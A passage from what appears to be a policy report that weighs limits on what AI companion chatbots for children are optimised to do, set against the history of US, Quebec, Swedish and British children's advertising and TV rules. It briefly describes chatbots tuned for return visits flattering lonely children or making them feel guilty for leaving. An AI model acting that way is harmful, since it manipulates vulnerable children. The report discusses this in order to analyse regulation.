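The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", which made them likely to find descriptions of addiction. The forum has more than 2.5 million members, and teenagers who use chatbots casually have little reason to post about it. The study shows that severe attachment happens and what it involves, but not how common it is.

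The problem in these accounts is a pattern that builds up over weeks. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and experts in developmental psychology excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.AI. Parents tended to react to a single alarming event, such as a flirtatious line or a mention of suicide, while experts looked for repetition, such as growing dependence. A behaviour rule enforced by checking individual messages matches the parents' approach. It would pass a chatbot that sends a lonely boy a thousand friendly, harmless messages a week, even if the chatbot's objective rewards return visits and so shapes the whole pattern.

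### When the companion goes away

Embodied, a Californian company, sold a robot called Moxie for about $800 to help children aged five to ten practise social skills. In December 2024 the company announced that a funding round had collapsed and that the robots would soon stop working, because they depended on its servers. Parents posted videos of children crying as they heard the news. The company offered a letter to help parents explain the shutdown, and later released software that let technically skilled owners run Moxie from a computer at home.

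After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI chose to end minors' relationships with its chatbots. It announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November, which gave them about four weeks to say goodbye. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day.

Videos of crying children are easy to overinterpret, since children also cry over lost teddy bears and most recover. The Reddit accounts suggest that the effect of a cut-off varies. In their larger collection of posts, Namvarpour and colleagues found grief and distress over outages and changed models. But frustration with the platform's restrictions helped some teenage Character.AI users stop, as did recognizing the harm and returning to life offline.

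Limiting the objective of an AI companion could itself make a child feel that she had lost a friend. If a company retrained a companion so that it was no longer optimized to keep children talking, a child who had used it for a year might find that her friend had become colder overnight, much as some adults did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Lawmakers could reduce the shock by requiring notice and a gradual change, and could avoid it for future users by applying the limit before a product goes on sale.

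### Whether attachment causes the harm

In the Canadian study, 57.7 percent of the students who had sought emotional support from AI met the threshold for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2 percent of the others. The threshold is a questionnaire score, not a diagnosis. After the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork and students' sense that they matter to others, those who had sought support were 26 percent more likely to meet the threshold, down from about twice as likely. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that the link was similar in younger and older students.

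The same numbers also imply that roughly 35 percent of students with serious emotional problems had turned to a chatbot for support, compared with 14 percent of students without them. One would expect this gap if unhappy children went looking for help and the chatbots had no effect on them. The adjustment for loneliness is also hard to interpret. If loneliness drives children to chatbots, the researchers were right to remove its influence, but if chatbots make children lonelier, they removed part of the harm from their estimate. Bonnesen said the result does not mean that AI is causing the problems.

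Following the same children over time can help show whether distress leads to dependence on AI or dependence leads to distress. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology Panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more dependent on AI in the second, but dependence in the first survey did not predict worse mental health later. This suggests that distress comes first. However, the study asked about AI in general, and it began before today's companion chatbots were widespread.

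Few newer studies follow the same children over time. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its 2026 survey with different children each time, so it will show whether children in general become lonelier, but not whether heavy users do. The lead researcher on a study of US children's AI use has called for such studies, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026).

The best-known randomized trial, a month-long study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, involved adults. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or open-ended ones on any topic they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help at first, but the advantage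 faded among heavy users.

The link between the heaviest use and worse outcomes is only a correlation, like the Canadian result, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Its random assignments do show that design can change how attached people become, the finding that matters most for a rule on optimization objectives. We don't know whether a 13-year-old would respond the same way.

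Self-reports are also hard to interpret. Common Sense Media reports that 42 percent of children who use AI daily would find it hard to give up for a month, and counts this as a sign of dependency. But its definition of AI includes homework tools and search summaries, so some of these children may rely on AI for schoolwork without being attached to a chatbot. Reports of benefit have a similar weakness, since people may rate a chatbot highly because it flatters them, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did.

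Still, the benefits are plausible, especially for children with few people to talk to. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39 percent of users had applied a social skill in real life after practising it with a companion, most often starting a conversation. The parents and experts Yu and colleagues interviewed also saw value in rehearsing relationships, provided the conversations suited the child's age. Horváth describes a trial of 210 adults in which those who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, improved more than those on a waiting list. This result weakens the argument that emotional conversations with machines are harmful in themselves, though it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would help a child.

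The case for banning companion chatbots for children depends heavily on whether chatbots cause distress or distressed children turn to chatbots. If distress comes first, a ban could take away a source of comfort and leave the distress in place. The case for limiting what chatbots are trained to optimize depends less on the answer. More than half of the Canadian students who confided in chatbots had serious emotional problems, whatever the reason, so a company that trains on children's reactions to such conversations would be learning largely from children who are struggling. If those children return most often when a chatbot agrees with them or makes them feel guilty for leaving, rewarding return visits will reinforce that behaviour.

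*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommends that the UK's AI Security Institute collect data on companion use over time, including through controlled experiments and aggregated data from companies. A company that already runs A/B tests could, with parents' consent, ask the children in each group after three months how lonely they feel, and compare their answers with each group's return rate.

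## Banning advertising to children: the United States and Quebec

A television network that sells advertising earns more when more children watch, so it has a reason to choose programmes by audience size, much as a chatbot company may choose models by return visits. Governments have rarely tried to control how networks choose programmes, but some have restricted the advertising that makes a child's attention worth money. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed to ban much of the television advertising that children saw, but it dropped the proposal three years later. In 1980 the Canadian province of Quebec banned commercial advertising to children under 13, and the ban is still in force.

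### The American proposal

The FTC acted on petitions from campaigners. According to the Cato Institute's *The FTC and Children's Advertising*, Action for Children's Television petitioned for a ban on televised candy advertising aimed at children, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest petitioned for one on advertising for high-sugar snacks. Consumers Union also petitioned, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration urged the FTC to act because of the damage to children's teeth.

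The FTC's staff went further than the petitioners had asked. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, sets out the three remedies on which the agency invited comment in April 1978:

1. Ban all television advertising, for any product, directed to or seen by audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand its selling purpose. The staff first drew this line at eight.
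2. Ban television advertising for the foods most dangerous to teeth when a significant share of the audience was aged 8 to 11.
3. Require advertisers of other sugary foods that reached this older group to pay for nutritional or health messages as a counterweight.

The first remedy would have stopped advertisements for cars as well as cereal, because it depended on who was watching, not the product.

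### What young children make of a commercial

*Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Westen, 2006), a talk by the official who ran the rulemaking, reports that children aged 2 to 11 watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugary products. Psychologists told the agency that children of three to five thought the characters were real and lived inside the television set. Slightly older children said they could tell a commercial from a programme, but when asked to explain the difference, they said the commercial was funnier.

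The FTC's case depended on whether children understand that a commercial is made to sell them something, which is a different skill from recognizing a commercial. In earlier cases, the FTC had treated leaving out an important fact as a form of deception. For example, it had acted against advertisements in which actors dressed as doctors recommended a product. Westen's team reasoned that a child who does not know that Tony the Tiger is selling cereal is missing the most important fact about him, even if the rest of the advertisement is truthful.

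After hearings and more than 60,000 pages of written comments, the staff concluded in 1981 that children aged six and under could not understand or evaluate the persuasive message of advertising. Beales thought the effort misguided and Westen still believed in it 25 years later, but both report this finding without disputing it. A nine-year-old may know what a commercial is for and still want the cereal, so the staff argued separately that older children could not weigh a sweet taste now against tooth decay later.

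### The campaign against the rule

In *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, admits that he was seriously wrong to expect the proposal to be fairly safe from attack. He had thought few politicians would want to side with junk food against children. But in March 1978 *The Washington Post*, usually friendly to the agency, wrote that the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". Opponents could then present the rule as an attack on parents' authority, although Pertschuk had meant to present it as a defence of the family.

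Makers of cereal, sugar, candy and toys joined the broadcasters in opposing the proposal. So did wheat farmers and cigarette companies. The cigarette companies did not advertise to children but feared they would be next. The industries raised $16 million to fight the proposal, which Westen puts at a quarter of the FTC's budget, and at one point representatives of 32 companies and trade associations were meeting to coordinate their lobbying. Westen thinks the FTC staff provoked some of this opposition by putting every remedy into one proceeding.

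Advertisers also tried to remove Pertschuk from the case. He had said in a November 1977 speech that advertisers exploit children's credulity, and four trade associations asked him to step aside. When he refused, they sued, and the cereal maker Kellogg later joined them. A district court ruled in November 1978 that he had prejudged the facts and barred him from taking part. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). The lower court had used the standard for an official judging one company's past conduct. The appeal judges held that writing a general rule is closer to legislating, and that a commissioner doing so must step aside only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind". Pertschuk withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair, which left four commissioners to vote.

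Congress did more damage than the courts. The FTC needed Congress to renew its spending authority periodically, and *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes how a range of industries used the renewal bill to retaliate. Funeral directors and insurers used it to seek relief from other FTC inquiries. Congress let the agency's funding lapse, and the agency shut down briefly in the spring of 1980.

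The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act became law on May 28, 1980. It barred the FTC from issuing any rule in the children's advertising proceeding, or in a substantially similar one, on the ground that the advertising was unfair. The FTC could still bring cases against individual advertisers for unfairness and could, in theory, write a rule based on deception.

Losing unfairness as a legal ground mattered because the proposal relied on its flexibility. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The “kid vid” crusade*, noted at the time that unfairness had few legal precedents, while deception was well established but more confining. Tooth decay fits unfairness much better than deception. An advertisement for a chocolate bar can be truthful, and a ten-year-old can know exactly what it is for, so it is hard to say that it deceives anyone.

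### Why the staff found no workable ban

The FTC's staff then reviewed the record to see whether deception alone could support a rule. In March 1981 they recommended ending the proceeding. They wrote that children's advertising was a legitimate cause for public concern, but that the agency had no workable way to deal with it through a rule.

The main difficulty was that young children did not watch television by themselves. The staff looked for programmes in which children aged two to six formed a large share of the audience. A threshold of 50 percent, or even 30 percent, would have covered only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, which was widely praised. A threshold of 20 percent would have covered 24 network programmes, most of them on weekend mornings, but only 13 percent of young children's viewing took place then. A child who saw 20,000 commercials a year, spread evenly across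 her viewing, would still have seen about 17,400 if weekend mornings had none. Up to 80 percent of the audience for the affected programmes would also have been old enough to understand advertising, so the reason for the ban did not apply to them.

The staff tried to define the ban without counting viewers. They considered banning advertisements "aimed at young children", but could not settle whether that meant the advertiser's intent or the advertisement's effect. They also considered banning advertisements during programmes aimed at young children, but young children's favourite programme was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy for adults. Requiring an on-screen explanation would not have helped, because a child who cannot understand what advertising is will not understand a notice about it either.

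An effective ban would also have taken away the advertising money that paid for children's television. The networks asked why they would keep making children's programmes that could not carry advertising. Westen thought the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, could require them to show children's programmes without advertising, but the FTC had no power to promise that.

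The two sugar remedies failed instead because nobody could say which foods they covered. Sugar content is a poor guide to tooth decay, which also depends on how long the food sticks to the teeth and how often a child eats it. A ban based on the actual risk to teeth might have stopped advertising for raisins and allowed it for soda. Potato chips were among the worst foods. A definition based on chocolate conflicted with a Swedish study that appeared to link eating more chocolate with less decay. Dental researchers did not agree on how to measure a food's effect. For the counter-messages, the staff had too little evidence to show, as they would have had to, that soft drink advertising gave children lasting false beliefs about nutrition.

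The FTC closed the proceeding in September 1981. Its official reasons, as summarized by Congress's auditors in the GAO report *Impact Of Congressional Review On Federal Trade Commission Decisionmaking And Rulemaking Processes* (1982), were that the factual questions might never be settled, that trying to settle them would cost too much, and that the agency doubted it could devise a remedy it could justify.

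### Quebec's test

Section 248 of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act, which the legislature passed in 1978, has prohibited commercial advertising directed at children under 13 since April 1980. The ban covers all media, including print and, today, websites and apps. Regulations exempt some advertising, including shop windows, packaging and advertisements in children's magazines, but set conditions on what the exempt advertisements may do.

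Section 249 requires a court deciding whether an advertisement is directed at children to consider its context, particularly the nature and intended purpose of the product, how the advertisement is presented, and when and where it appears. An advertisement for a doll, with a jingle and a cartoon, shown on a Saturday morning, is directed at children by all three criteria. An advertisement for a family car in the same slot probably is not, because neither the car nor the way it is presented appeals much to a six-year-old. A toy advertisement in an evening programme for the whole family is a harder case, but the law does not exempt an advertisement just because the programme is meant for adults or a mixed audience.

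The FTC's staff had looked for a single measure that would divide programmes into two groups. Quebec's test classifies advertisements instead, and strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. Audience share is still a factor. The consumer protection office that enforces the law has treated children as a significant part of a television audience once they reach 15 percent of it, which is lower than the 20 percent that troubled the FTC's staff. The lower threshold does less harm in Quebec because broadcasters can still sell advertising time during programmes that cross it to car makers and banks.

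This flexibility means a cereal maker cannot always tell in advance whether an advertisement with a cartoon rabbit and a family breakfast table counts as directed at children. The office publishes guidance and will review advertisements before they run, and disputed cases go to court. In 2009, for example, the food company Saputo pleaded guilty over its use of a gorilla mascot to market snack cakes in day-care centres, a promotion that could not have been identified from television audience figures.

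### Irwin Toy

Irwin Toy, a Canadian toy company, asked Quebec's courts in 1980 to strike the ban down. It lost at trial but won on appeal. In 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by three votes to two, in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Quebec*.

The majority agreed with the company that advertising is expression the constitution protects, because it conveys meaning, and that Quebec had set out to restrict it because of its content. But Canada's constitution permits reasonable limits on rights if a government can justify them. The judges therefore asked whether Quebec's aim was important enough, whether a ban would serve it, whether the ban restricted expression as little as was reasonably possible, and whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

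The Canadian judges found the aim important because young children are especially open to manipulation by advertising. As evidence, they cited the FTC staff's 1981 report, published less than a decade earlier, which had recommended dropping the American rule. The report had also found that young children cannot recognize persuasion, and the judges concluded from this that television advertising directed at young children is inherently manipulative. Westen describes the report as "a kind of a message in a bottle" to future campaigners.

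The evidence was much stronger for children aged 6 and under than for those aged 7 to 12, and Quebec's ban covered both groups. The majority still accepted the higher age limit. They held that when social scientists disagree and a legislature is protecting a vulnerable group, it needs a reasonable basis for where it draws the line but does not have to choose the least ambitious option. The rest of Canada relied largely on an advertising code that allowed commercials to children under certain conditions, and the majority thought Quebec was entitled to go further. They also counted in the ban's favour that toy companies could still advertise to parents.

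The two dissenting judges thought Quebec had not shown that advertising harmed children's welfare, and that a total ban for everyone under 13 went too far. If one more judge had agreed with them, Quebec's ban would have ended too.

### Whether the ban changed what families bought

The best-known estimate of the ban's effect comes from *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (2011), by the economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis. They used surveys of household spending from 1984 to 1992. Quebec and neighboring Ontario differ in language, income and cooking, so a simple comparison of the two would have shown little about the ban's effect. Dhar and Baylis instead used triple differences, which compares gaps between groups rather than the groups themselves.

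Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose that in Ontario 40 percent of households with children buy fast food in a given week, compared with 30 percent of households without children. Among French speakers in Quebec, the figures are 35 and 30 percent. The gap between the two kinds of household is 10 percentage points in Ontario and 5 among French speakers in Quebec, a difference of 5 points. Suppose also that the same comparison for English speakers in Quebec, whose children watched a lot of television from outside the province, gives a difference of only 1 point. The estimated effect of the ban is the remaining 4 points.

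Dhar and Baylis found that the ban made affected households 13 percent less likely to buy fast food in a given week but did not change how much they spent when they did. They estimated that it reduced total spending by US$88 million a year.

The method controls for anything that affects all parents, all French speakers or everyone in Quebec, but not for something particular to French-speaking parents in Quebec, such as a stronger habit of feeding children at home. Data from the 1970s, before the ban, would have helped to rule that out, but the surveys begin four years after the ban started. The study also measures spending, not diet or weight, and a family that skipped the burger restaurant could have bought frozen pizza instead. The estimate is good evidence that the ban had an effect, but weaker evidence of how large the effect was.

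*A Quasi-Experiment Assessing the Effectiveness of TV Advertising Directed to Children* (1990), an earlier study by the marketing researcher Marvin Goldberg, supports the same conclusion. Goldberg compared English- and French-speaking children in Montreal. The English-speaking children watched more American commercial television, which the ban could not cover. They also recognized more toys and reported having more children's cereals at home. The two groups differed in other ways too, but Goldberg found the pattern at different levels of family income.

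Both studies rely on the ban's largest gap, which was American television. Quebec could regulate advertisers and stations in the province, but American signals crossed the border freely, and a child who understood English could watch them. The language barrier protected the French-speaking majority from American advertising. A province that shared a language with the United States would probably have gained much less from the ban.

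### Sweden and Britain

Sweden had a similar problem with satellite channels from abroad. When it allowed commercial television on its main broadcast network in 1991, it banned advertising designed to attract the attention of children under 12. It also barred characters from children's programmes from appearing in commercials. But the channel TV3 broadcast to Swedish homes from London, under British rules. In the *De Agostini* case of 1997, which concerned commercials for a children's magazine about dinosaurs, the European Court of Justice held that Sweden could not apply its children's advertising ban to programmes broadcast from another member state, because European law left that regulation to the country of broadcast. The ban still applied to channels based in Sweden, but not to their competitors broadcasting from other member states.

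Britain has restricted advertising for certain foods instead of banning all advertising to children. From 2007 it kept advertisements for foods high in fat, salt or sugar out of programmes that appealed particularly to children under 16. A programme counted if children's share of its audience was at least 20 percent higher than their share of potential viewers. If children were 15 percent of potential viewers, for example, the rule applied once they made up 18 percent of the audience. A Saturday evening talent show could have a million children watching and still fall below the threshold because so many adults watched too, a difficulty the FTC had also faced.

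The limits that took effect on January 5, 2026 no longer depend on who is watching. They ban television advertisements for "less healthy" food and drink between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and paid online advertisements for them at any hour. A product counts as less healthy if it belongs to a listed category, such as soft drinks, breakfast cereals or pizza, and fails a scoring system that adds points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and salt and subtracts points for fruit and vegetables, fibre and protein. The FTC's staff had no such test in 1981. Nutritionists can still dispute individual scores, but an advertiser can work out from the recipe whether a product counts as less healthy under the rules.

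The new limits apply only to companies with at least 250 employees. After pressure from the industry, the government also exempted brand advertisements that do not show an identifiable less healthy product, so a burger chain can still advertise its name and its restaurants at teatime. The government predicted that the limits would remove 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets, but that forecast will be hard to check if companies move their budgets into brand advertising.

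| Rule | Age protected | What decides whether an advertisement is covered | Who made the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's first remedy, 1978 (never adopted) | Under 8, later 6 and under | Share of young children in the audience | An agency, under a general law |
| Quebec, 1980 | Under 13 | Product, presentation, time and place | The provincial legislature |
| Sweden, 1991 | Under 12 | Whether its design is meant to attract children's attention | The national parliament |
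| Britain, 2026 | Children, by limiting what everyone sees | The food's category and score, and the time of day | Parliament, with details in regulations |

### Why one ban failed and the other lasted

The people involved in the American attempt disagree about why it failed. Westen says the FTC stopped mainly for political reasons, though the substantive problems were also very difficult. Beales acknowledges that the industries lobbied hard, but thinks Congress was reacting to a proposal that went far beyond the proper role of government. Both have a stake in the answer, since Westen designed the rule and Beales was arguing in 2004 against a new ban on food advertising.

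The timing supports Westen's account. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980, and by March 1981 there were no longer enough votes for a rule. Even a perfect definition of children's advertising would not have changed that. But politics cannot explain why officials who wanted the rule, and had three years and a huge record to work with, could not write one. They had little reason to exaggerate the drafting problems in a document they hoped others would use.

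Constitutional law only partly explains why the American proposal failed. In 1978 the FTC's staff thought free-speech law allowed the proposal, and no court ever ruled on it. American courts have since given advertising more protection, so the same rule would be harder to defend in court today. In Canada, the main threat to Quebec's ban was constitutional, and the ban survived partly because the judges let the legislature decide how to interpret uncertain evidence.

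Legal authority probably matters most, because it also made the drafting problem worse. The FTC could act only against unfair or deceptive practices. Its staff had to limit the ban to children who could not understand selling, because only then could they call an advertisement deceptive merely for selling something. These children were the least likely to form an audience separate from older viewers. Quebec's legislature did not have to prove deception. It could set the age limit at 13, which covered most of the audience for cartoons and toys, and leave borderline cases to a regulator and the courts. The D.C. Circuit made a related point when it ruled for Pertschuk. The judges wrote that if Congress itself had declared some children's advertising unfair, they would "barely pause" over a claim that the lawmakers had prejudged the issue.

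A later American rule supports this reading. In the early 1990s, television advertisements urged children to call Santa Claus or the Easter Bunny on premium-rate lines, at about $2 for the first minute. Congress passed a law on premium-rate lines in 1992, and under it the FTC banned advertising them to children under 12, except for genuine educational services. This time the agency had specific legal authority, and a premium-rate number is much easier to identify than a food that causes tooth decay. Beales adds that parents could refuse to buy cereal but had no way to refuse the phone charges.

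A rule on what AI products may optimize would meet the same difficulty, because both children and adults use general chatbots, just as both watched *I Love Lucy*. Quebec's approach would handle a mixed audience better, but it works because anyone can watch an advertisement and judge whether it is directed at children. An inspector could not tell from a chatbot's reply whether the company chose that version of the chatbot because it brought users back more often, and would need the company's training and testing records to find out.

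An advertising ban also leaves companies with other reasons to hold a child's attention. A Quebec station has less to gain than an American station from a large audience of seven-year-olds, because toy makers cannot pay it to reach them. But a story app that carries no advertising and charges parents a monthly fee earns more the longer the child keeps wanting it.

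## The Children's Television Act and its educational purpose test

Quebec's advertising ban removed one reason to hold a child's attention. After the FTC's attempt at a ban failed, the US Congress passed the Children's Television Act of 1990, which let stations keep selling advertising in children's programmes, within limits, but required them to broadcast educational programmes as well. The Act is the closest older example of a law about what a children's product is for, and officials spent years working out how to tell an educational cartoon from an ordinary one.

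### Voluntary guidelines and their repeal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a separate agency from the FTC, licenses American television stations. Stations use the public airwaves for free and must serve the public interest in return. In 1974, after petitions from Action for Children's Television, the FCC concluded that stations had a "special obligation" to children. According to The Harvard Crimson's *A Smurfy Law* (1992), the FCC wanted better scheduling, a clear separation between programmes and commercials, and an end to programme hosts selling products. It also issued voluntary guidelines on advertising and programming. The FCC's only check was a space on the licence renewal form where stations could describe their efforts.

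In 1984 the FCC, by then led by President Reagan's appointees, dropped the guidelines. It reasoned that competition would serve children well enough, since cable and public television also offered programmes for them. Cartoons built around toys, such as *G.I. Joe* and *Transformers*, multiplied. Squire Rushnell, a former head of children's television at ABC, calculated that the three big commercial networks' educational programmes for children fell from a combined 11¼ hours a week in 1980 to 1¾ hours in 1990, according to the FCC's *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995). The National Association of Broadcasters disputed the 1980 figure and noted that stations also bought programmes from other suppliers.

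### Two duties in one law

The Children's Television Act of 1990 limits advertising during programmes for children aged 12 and under to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. Its educational purpose test requires the FCC to consider at each licence renewal how far a station has served children's "educational and informational needs", including through programmes "specifically designed" to do so.

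Congress added the second duty because it thought the market would not supply such programmes. The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) explains why. Advertisers pay less to reach children because they are a small audience with little buying power. Educational programmes also have to suit a narrow age range, so a programme that teaches four-year-olds to count loses ten-year-olds. A station that shows many such programmes therefore gives up revenue to rivals that show few.

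The Act did not change stations' incentive to choose programmes by audience size. They could still do so as long as some of what they broadcast met the educational duty, so they had a reason to meet that duty as cheaply as possible.

The FCC's first rules, in 1991, counted a programme as educational if it furthered the positive development of children aged 16 and under "in any respect", including their social and emotional needs. Stations had to show some full-length educational programmes, but the FCC set no minimum hours or time of day. Peggy Charren, the founder of Action for Children's Television, told Education Week (1991) that it would have been "hard for them to put together something that is weaker". She welcomed a requirement that stations keep summaries of their educational programmes, because campaigners could then check them.

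### The Jetsons and G.I. Joe

In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, examined those summaries in renewal applications from 58 stations. *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare* (Walsh, 1992) reports that some stations had listed *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family in the future, and reruns of the 1950s comedy *Leave It to Beaver* as educational. A Detroit station counted an episode of *Super Mario Brothers 4* because a dinosaur in it gains self-confidence. Another station listed *G.I. Joe*, whose heroes "fight against an evil that has the capabilities of mass destruction of society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Asks Public* (1993). Some stations had bought new educational programmes but showed them at 5:30 or 6 in the morning.

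Kunkel and Canepa (1994), in *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, studied 48 stations that sought licence renewal in 1992. On average, the stations claimed to air about three and a half hours a week of programmes specifically designed to educate children. Kunkel and Canepa questioned the educational value of many of these programmes.

A lawyer for the broadcasters' association told Walsh that stations had listed everything that might count because they did not know how the FCC would react. This is plausible for the first round of applications, but in 1995 the FCC found that stations were still listing entertainment as specifically designed to educate. The claims were silly, but many were hard to call false under the 1991 definition because almost any story with a moral furthers a child's development in some respect.

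In 1993 the FCC tried to tighten its approach without a new rule. It announced that it no longer considered *The Jetsons* or *The Flintstones* educational, and it held up seven stations' renewals, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *FCC and 7 A.M. Follies*. But ruling out two cartoons did not give stations a standard for judging other programs.

### "A significant purpose"

The FCC suggested in 1993 that education should be the "primary" purpose of a qualifying programme, with entertainment second. Disney, CBS and the makers of *Sesame Street* objected that this was a false choice because children will not watch a programme that bores them. The American Psychological Association supported "primary". Disney proposed "significant purpose" instead, and the FCC adopted it.

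The new definition, which took effect in September 1997, covered what the FCC called core programming. A core programme had to:

1. have educating and informing children aged 16 and under as a significant purpose;
2. come with a written educational objective and a target age group;
3. air between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.;
4. run at least weekly, on a regular schedule;
5. last at least 30 minutes;
6. carry a label identifying it as educational.

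Only the first item requires a judgement about purpose. Anyone can check most of the others with a television guide and a clock. On purpose, the FCC explained that education had to be more than an incidental goal, and that a station could not turn entertainment into core programming by adding a message at the beginning or end. The 7 a.m. start was based on audience figures, which showed 1.3 million children watching at 6 a.m. on weekdays and 5.1 million at 7 a.m.

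The FCC also set a benchmark of three hours a week, averaged over six months. A station that met it could expect routine approval of this part of its renewal. A station that fell slightly short could show an equal commitment through a mix of specials and short segments. Any other station had to persuade the full commission. The benchmark was a safe harbour, but most stations treated it as a quota.

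Stations decided for themselves which programmes had an educational purpose. The FCC said it would usually rely on their good faith and would review a programme only as a last resort. It expected parents and local groups to do most of the checking, using the labels and quarterly public reports that explained how each programme qualified. The makers of *Sesame Street* had proposed two stronger checks, independent educational advisers and tests of whether programmes worked, but the FCC required neither.

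The commissioners approved the rules 4–0, days after broadcasters and campaigners reached a deal at a White House meeting. People still disagreed about which shows would count. White House officials thought *The Cosby Show* and the teenage comedy *Saved by the Bell* would probably qualify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Little Light From the TV Set*.

### What the stations broadcast

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center rated programmes that Philadelphia's commercial stations labelled educational. They watched three episodes of nearly every programme and scored them on whether the lesson was clear, central to the story, suited to the target age and useful in a child's life, then combined these scores with an overall judgement of quality. In 2008 the advocacy group Children Now published a national study using a different scale.

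| Season | Programmes rated | Highly educational | Moderately | Minimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Philadelphia stations | 29% | 46% | About 25% |
| 1998–99 | 44 in Philadelphia | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 1999–2000 | 41 in Philadelphia | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| 2007–08 | 30 widely shown programmes, from 24 markets | 13% | Just over 60% | 23% |

The Philadelphia figures come from Schmitt (1999), *The Three-Hour Rule*, and Jordan (2000), *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?*. Schmitt also rated programmes from elsewhere in the country, 405 episodes in all, and found a similar spread. Producers supplied many of the tapes and could have picked their best episodes, but a comparison with randomly taped episodes found little difference overall.

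The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says* describes the later study, in which students scored 90 episodes on six criteria. An episode needed at least 11 points out of 12 to count as highly educational, so the decline in the top category may partly reflect a stricter scale. In every season, though, between a fifth and a quarter of the programmes labelled educational taught very little.

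The time limits had a clearer effect than the purpose test. Schmitt found that the number of educational hours in Philadelphia had stayed fairly stable since January 1997, but that stations had moved programmes out of the hours before dawn. According to HispanicAd's *FCC Study* (2000), the FCC's own three-year review of 130 stations concluded that they were meeting the benchmark.

Few stations went much beyond three hours. Philadelphia's averaged 3.4 hours in 1999–2000, and in the 2008 study 59 percent of stations offered exactly the minimum and only 3 percent offered more than four hours. Stations had claimed an average of more than three hours in 1992, before any benchmark existed. The Cato Institute's *Regulation in Newspeak* used similar figures to argue that the rule was unnecessary. But the 1992 figures included programmes like *The Jetsons*, so they mainly show that a count of hours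 means little unless someone checks which programmes are counted.

Stations also met the rule while giving up little valuable airtime. None of the educational programmes in Jordan's sample aired in prime time, and only 7 percent of the hours fell on weekday afternoons, when many children watch. The CBS station moved two Saturday programmes 16 times in 26 weeks to make room for sport, and it moved one of them to 5 a.m.

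Philadelphia's educational programmes also shifted towards older children. Between 1998 and 2000 the share aimed at teenagers rose from 23 to 36 percent, while the share for preschoolers fell from 14 to 7 percent. The weakest programmes were more likely to be for teenagers, and many were about sport. The FCC had recognised in 1995 that stations had an incentive to favour teenagers, because teenagers spend more, their programmes attract adults, and the limits on advertising stop at age 12. A station could meet its educational duty with a basketball magazine show and still avoid the advertising limits.

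None of these studies tested whether children learned anything. Researchers had found that toddlers learn more from a familiar character, but the rule did not require stations to show that any child had learned from their programmes. Jordan later acknowledged in On Wisconsin's *What Is Educational Television?* that nobody knew what children took away from the many network programmes that taught social lessons such as honesty or cooperation.

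### Challenging a station's claim

The FCC expected the public to object when a station mislabelled a programme. The United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination with a long record of media campaigning, and the Center for Digital Democracy did so when they opposed licence renewals for two Washington stations. Next TV's *D.C. TV Licenses Challenged* reports that they disputed three programmes, *Miracle Pets*, *Ace Lightning* and *Stargate Infinity*. They argued that the stations fell short of three hours of educational programming without them.

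Such challenges were hard to win. In a 2015 decision on several stations' licence renewals, the FCC had to weigh the views of educational consultants who had helped develop the disputed programmes against those of experts who thought the programmes were not educational. It declined to substitute its own judgement for the stations' and renewed the licences, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC Renews Television Station Licenses After Challenges* (2015). The stations had already dropped the programmes once they were challenged, so the objectors got some of what they wanted. But a station that hires a consultant and writes down what a programme is meant to teach has a good defence, whatever its reason for choosing the programme.

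The largest penalty came in a more obvious case, after the Spanish-language network Univision counted *Cómplices al Rescate*, a serial drama about twin girls who swap lives, as educational. TV Tech's *Children's programming rules* describes how the United Church of Christ challenged Univision's station in Cleveland, among others, partly because its members and staff had watched the programmes and found them not educational. In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million, then a record for the FCC, to settle claims about 24 of its stations.

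Univision also needed the FCC to approve its sale to private investors, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. The payment showed that a false claim could be expensive. But because the case was settled, it produced no ruling on how much education a drama needs for education to count as a significant purpose.

### Characters who sell to their own viewers

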